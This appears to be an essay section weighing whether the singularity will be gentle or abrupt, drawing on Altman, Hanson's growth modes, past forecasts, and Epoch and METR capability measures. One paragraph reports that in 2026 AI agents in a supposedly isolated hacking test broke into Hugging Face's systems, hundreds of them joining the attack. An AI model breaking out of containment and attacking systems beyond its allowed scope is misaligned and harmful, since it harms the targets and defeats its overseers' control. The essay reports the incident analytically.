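Altman (2025) claimed in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had already started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do useful tasks in the physical world by 2027. Even so, he thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also expected new wonders to become routine and then be taken for granted.

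He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so the curve itself contains no singularity. For example, if a technology doubles in power every two years, it will be 32 times as powerful in ten years as it is now, and it is now 32 times as powerful as it was ten years ago.

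But Altman also wrote that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. That would make research 10 or 120 times faster, and progress would no longer follow the old curve. He called the help that AI already gives to AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His essay therefore presents the change as gentle mainly in how it will feel. He leads a company that is trying to build superintelligence, so he stands to benefit if people find the prospect manageable.

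Altman's opening image, that humanity is "past the event horizon", suits his argument surprisingly well, since a traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed its horizon. But she could never go back, so a change can be both smooth and irreversible.

Steady progress can also produce sudden events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. AI systems' general ability had been rising steadily for two years, but that rise gave Hugging Face no warning of when an attack would come. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade.

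### Growth has jumped before

Although Hanson criticised Vinge's argument for a fast transition, he thinks a very large jump in economic growth is possible. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of the world's economic output over the past two million years. His preferred version describes the whole history with three modes of growth. Output doubles at a steady rate within each mode, and each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

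| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | Not comparable |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times faster |
| A next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About 150 to 240 times faster |

The world economy doubled about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His doubling time for industry is shorter because his model treats the move from farming to industry as unfinished. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains the forager figure in round numbers. The population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings, or one every quarter of a million years.

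Hanson suggests that some kinds of growth become possible only when the economy is large or dense enough. This would explain how a new kind of growth can follow a very long period of steady growth. A Roman with a thousand years of perfect records would have seen output double about once, and he could not have predicted factories from that trend. Likewise, steady growth today is weak evidence against another jump.

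The next mode could also be short. According to Hanson, each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow 256-fold in eight doublings, or about four months. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the change to the new mode will take less than five years and happen within a century or so.

Three modes are few to generalise from, and Hanson admits that the data for the earliest periods are poor. Open Philanthropy reads the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) points out that people in almost any earlier period could have extrapolated that acceleration to infinity in the early twenty-first century. Hanson's best fit for a curve of this kind became infinite in 2004. But doubling times stopped shrinking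 around 1960.

The last sixty years therefore count against continuous acceleration but not against Hanson's modes, because his model predicts a steady doubling time between jumps. This also makes the model hard to test. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown, and Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

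Even if he is right about the next jump, the earlier ones abruptly changed the pace of progress without changing human nature. Farmers and factory workers belonged to the same species as foragers, and they still told jokes and mourned their dead.

### How the dated forecasts compare

Vinge named 2005 and 2030 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an audience that he stood by those dates. The year 2005 passed without a singularity, as he expected, and 2030 is still to come.

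In 2002, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and had made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He put the Singularity later, at about 2045, because he did not think passing the test would immediately change human identity.

The Turing test forecast looks good so far. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. The test in Kapor's bet is harder to pass because it requires two-hour interviews.

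One of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts was too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of that year, cost about $1,600 and did about 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second. Per dollar, that is about 400 times less than he forecast, though the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use would narrow the gap. If performance doubled every year, as he assumed, closing the 400-fold gap would take less than nine years.

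Forecasts from 2026 are divided. In July, estimates on the forecasting platform Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction, about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. The dates in the table assume that it arrives by then.

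| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | The Singularity | About 2045 |
| More, 2002 | A posthuman surge | 2020 to 2100, most likely mid-century |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals | 2050 |
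| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than top professionals | 2047 |

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between 2032 and 2050. A machine could pass a fixed set of tests long before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and teachers. The dates are also weak evidence of how abrupt the change would be. The transition could take an afternoon or the rest of the century, whether Vinge is right about 2030 or the experts are right about 2050.

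### What the measurements of 2026 show

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia explains that Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026, which is 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier and close to the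 trend.

If AI systems were already speeding up AI research enough to cause a runaway, the line should be bending upwards. It has no obvious bend so far, and a new training method is enough to explain the acceleration of 2024. But a small bend could easily fail to show in the index. Suppose the yearly gain rose by a tenth, from 14 points to 15.4. After two years the best score would be 2.8 points above the straight line, and Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for a single model can be about 5 points wide. The data count against a strong feedback loop up to now, but not against a weak one that is growing.

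METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. It measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

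An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the limit of the test. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that longer measurements are unreliable with its current tasks. Progress above that level could have doubled in speed or stopped, and no one could tell which from this test. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate, because a skilled person has to spend a month on a task to establish that it takes that long.

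Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. The index rises by equal amounts while the time horizon keeps doubling, though both describe roughly the same models. Similarly, each one-point step in earthquake magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32. An index can therefore rise in a straight line while the effects grow rapidly.

### Small steps to a different kind of being

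The greenish warbler, a small songbird, lives in a ring of forests around the Tibetan plateau. Its song changes gradually from one population to the next along both sides of the ring. Where the two ends meet in Siberia, the birds sing so differently that they usually ignore each other's songs and rarely interbreed, behaving like separate species.

Smooth progress could likewise lead to beings that are not human, and Max More believed it would. He expected a surge in which people would pass through intermediate stages, some much further along than others, but he called the result "an unprecedented break from the past" and thought that present-day humans would find it largely incomprehensible. Kurzweil expected an equally smooth rise but thought the result would still be human. Since they agreed that progress would be smooth, its smoothness could not settle their disagreement about whether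 the result would be human.

Damien Sullivan described an even less noticeable break in the 1998 debate. People might link their brains so closely that separate individuals dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income. Companies already combine many minds to do what none could do alone, so the economy might hardly change if those minds merged.

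Steady progress makes some kinds of break less likely because it gives people time to notice that a machine has the wrong values and to correct them before building the next machine. But people have to look for the problem, and neither the Epoch index nor METR's time horizon would reveal it. Other measurements would be more useful for judging a break in nature.

Researchers could track how much AI systems depend on people by counting, each year, the hours of human work behind each unit of computing, including work in mines and power stations. If that figure fell towards zero, machines would be approaching the independence that Roden calls disconnection, even if their test scores had stopped rising.

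Researchers could also track how much of what machines discover people can still learn, by repeating the AlphaZero experiment with each new generation of models, without first discarding the ideas that seem hard to teach. If experts could learn 80 per cent of one generation's new ideas in a month but only 10 per cent of the next generation's, machine knowledge would be moving out of reach of people with unaltered brains. The experiment would have to allow for better teaching methods, which could raise the share again.

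Researchers could also test whether values survive repeated copying. One model would train a successor, which would train another, and so on for twenty generations without human correction. Researchers would then test the last model on moral problems not used in training. Small losses would add up, so they could detect a drift in the last model that was too slight to detect in the second. The result would apply only to values that researchers knew how to test.

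For people who join themselves to machines, the relevant measure is Parfit's psychological connectedness. Doctors could record a person's memories, intentions and character traits before she received an implant, count how many remained ten years later, and compare the result with that for people of the same age without implants. They could begin with the few dozen people who have implants today, but a later study of people whose implants did part of their thinking would be much more informative.
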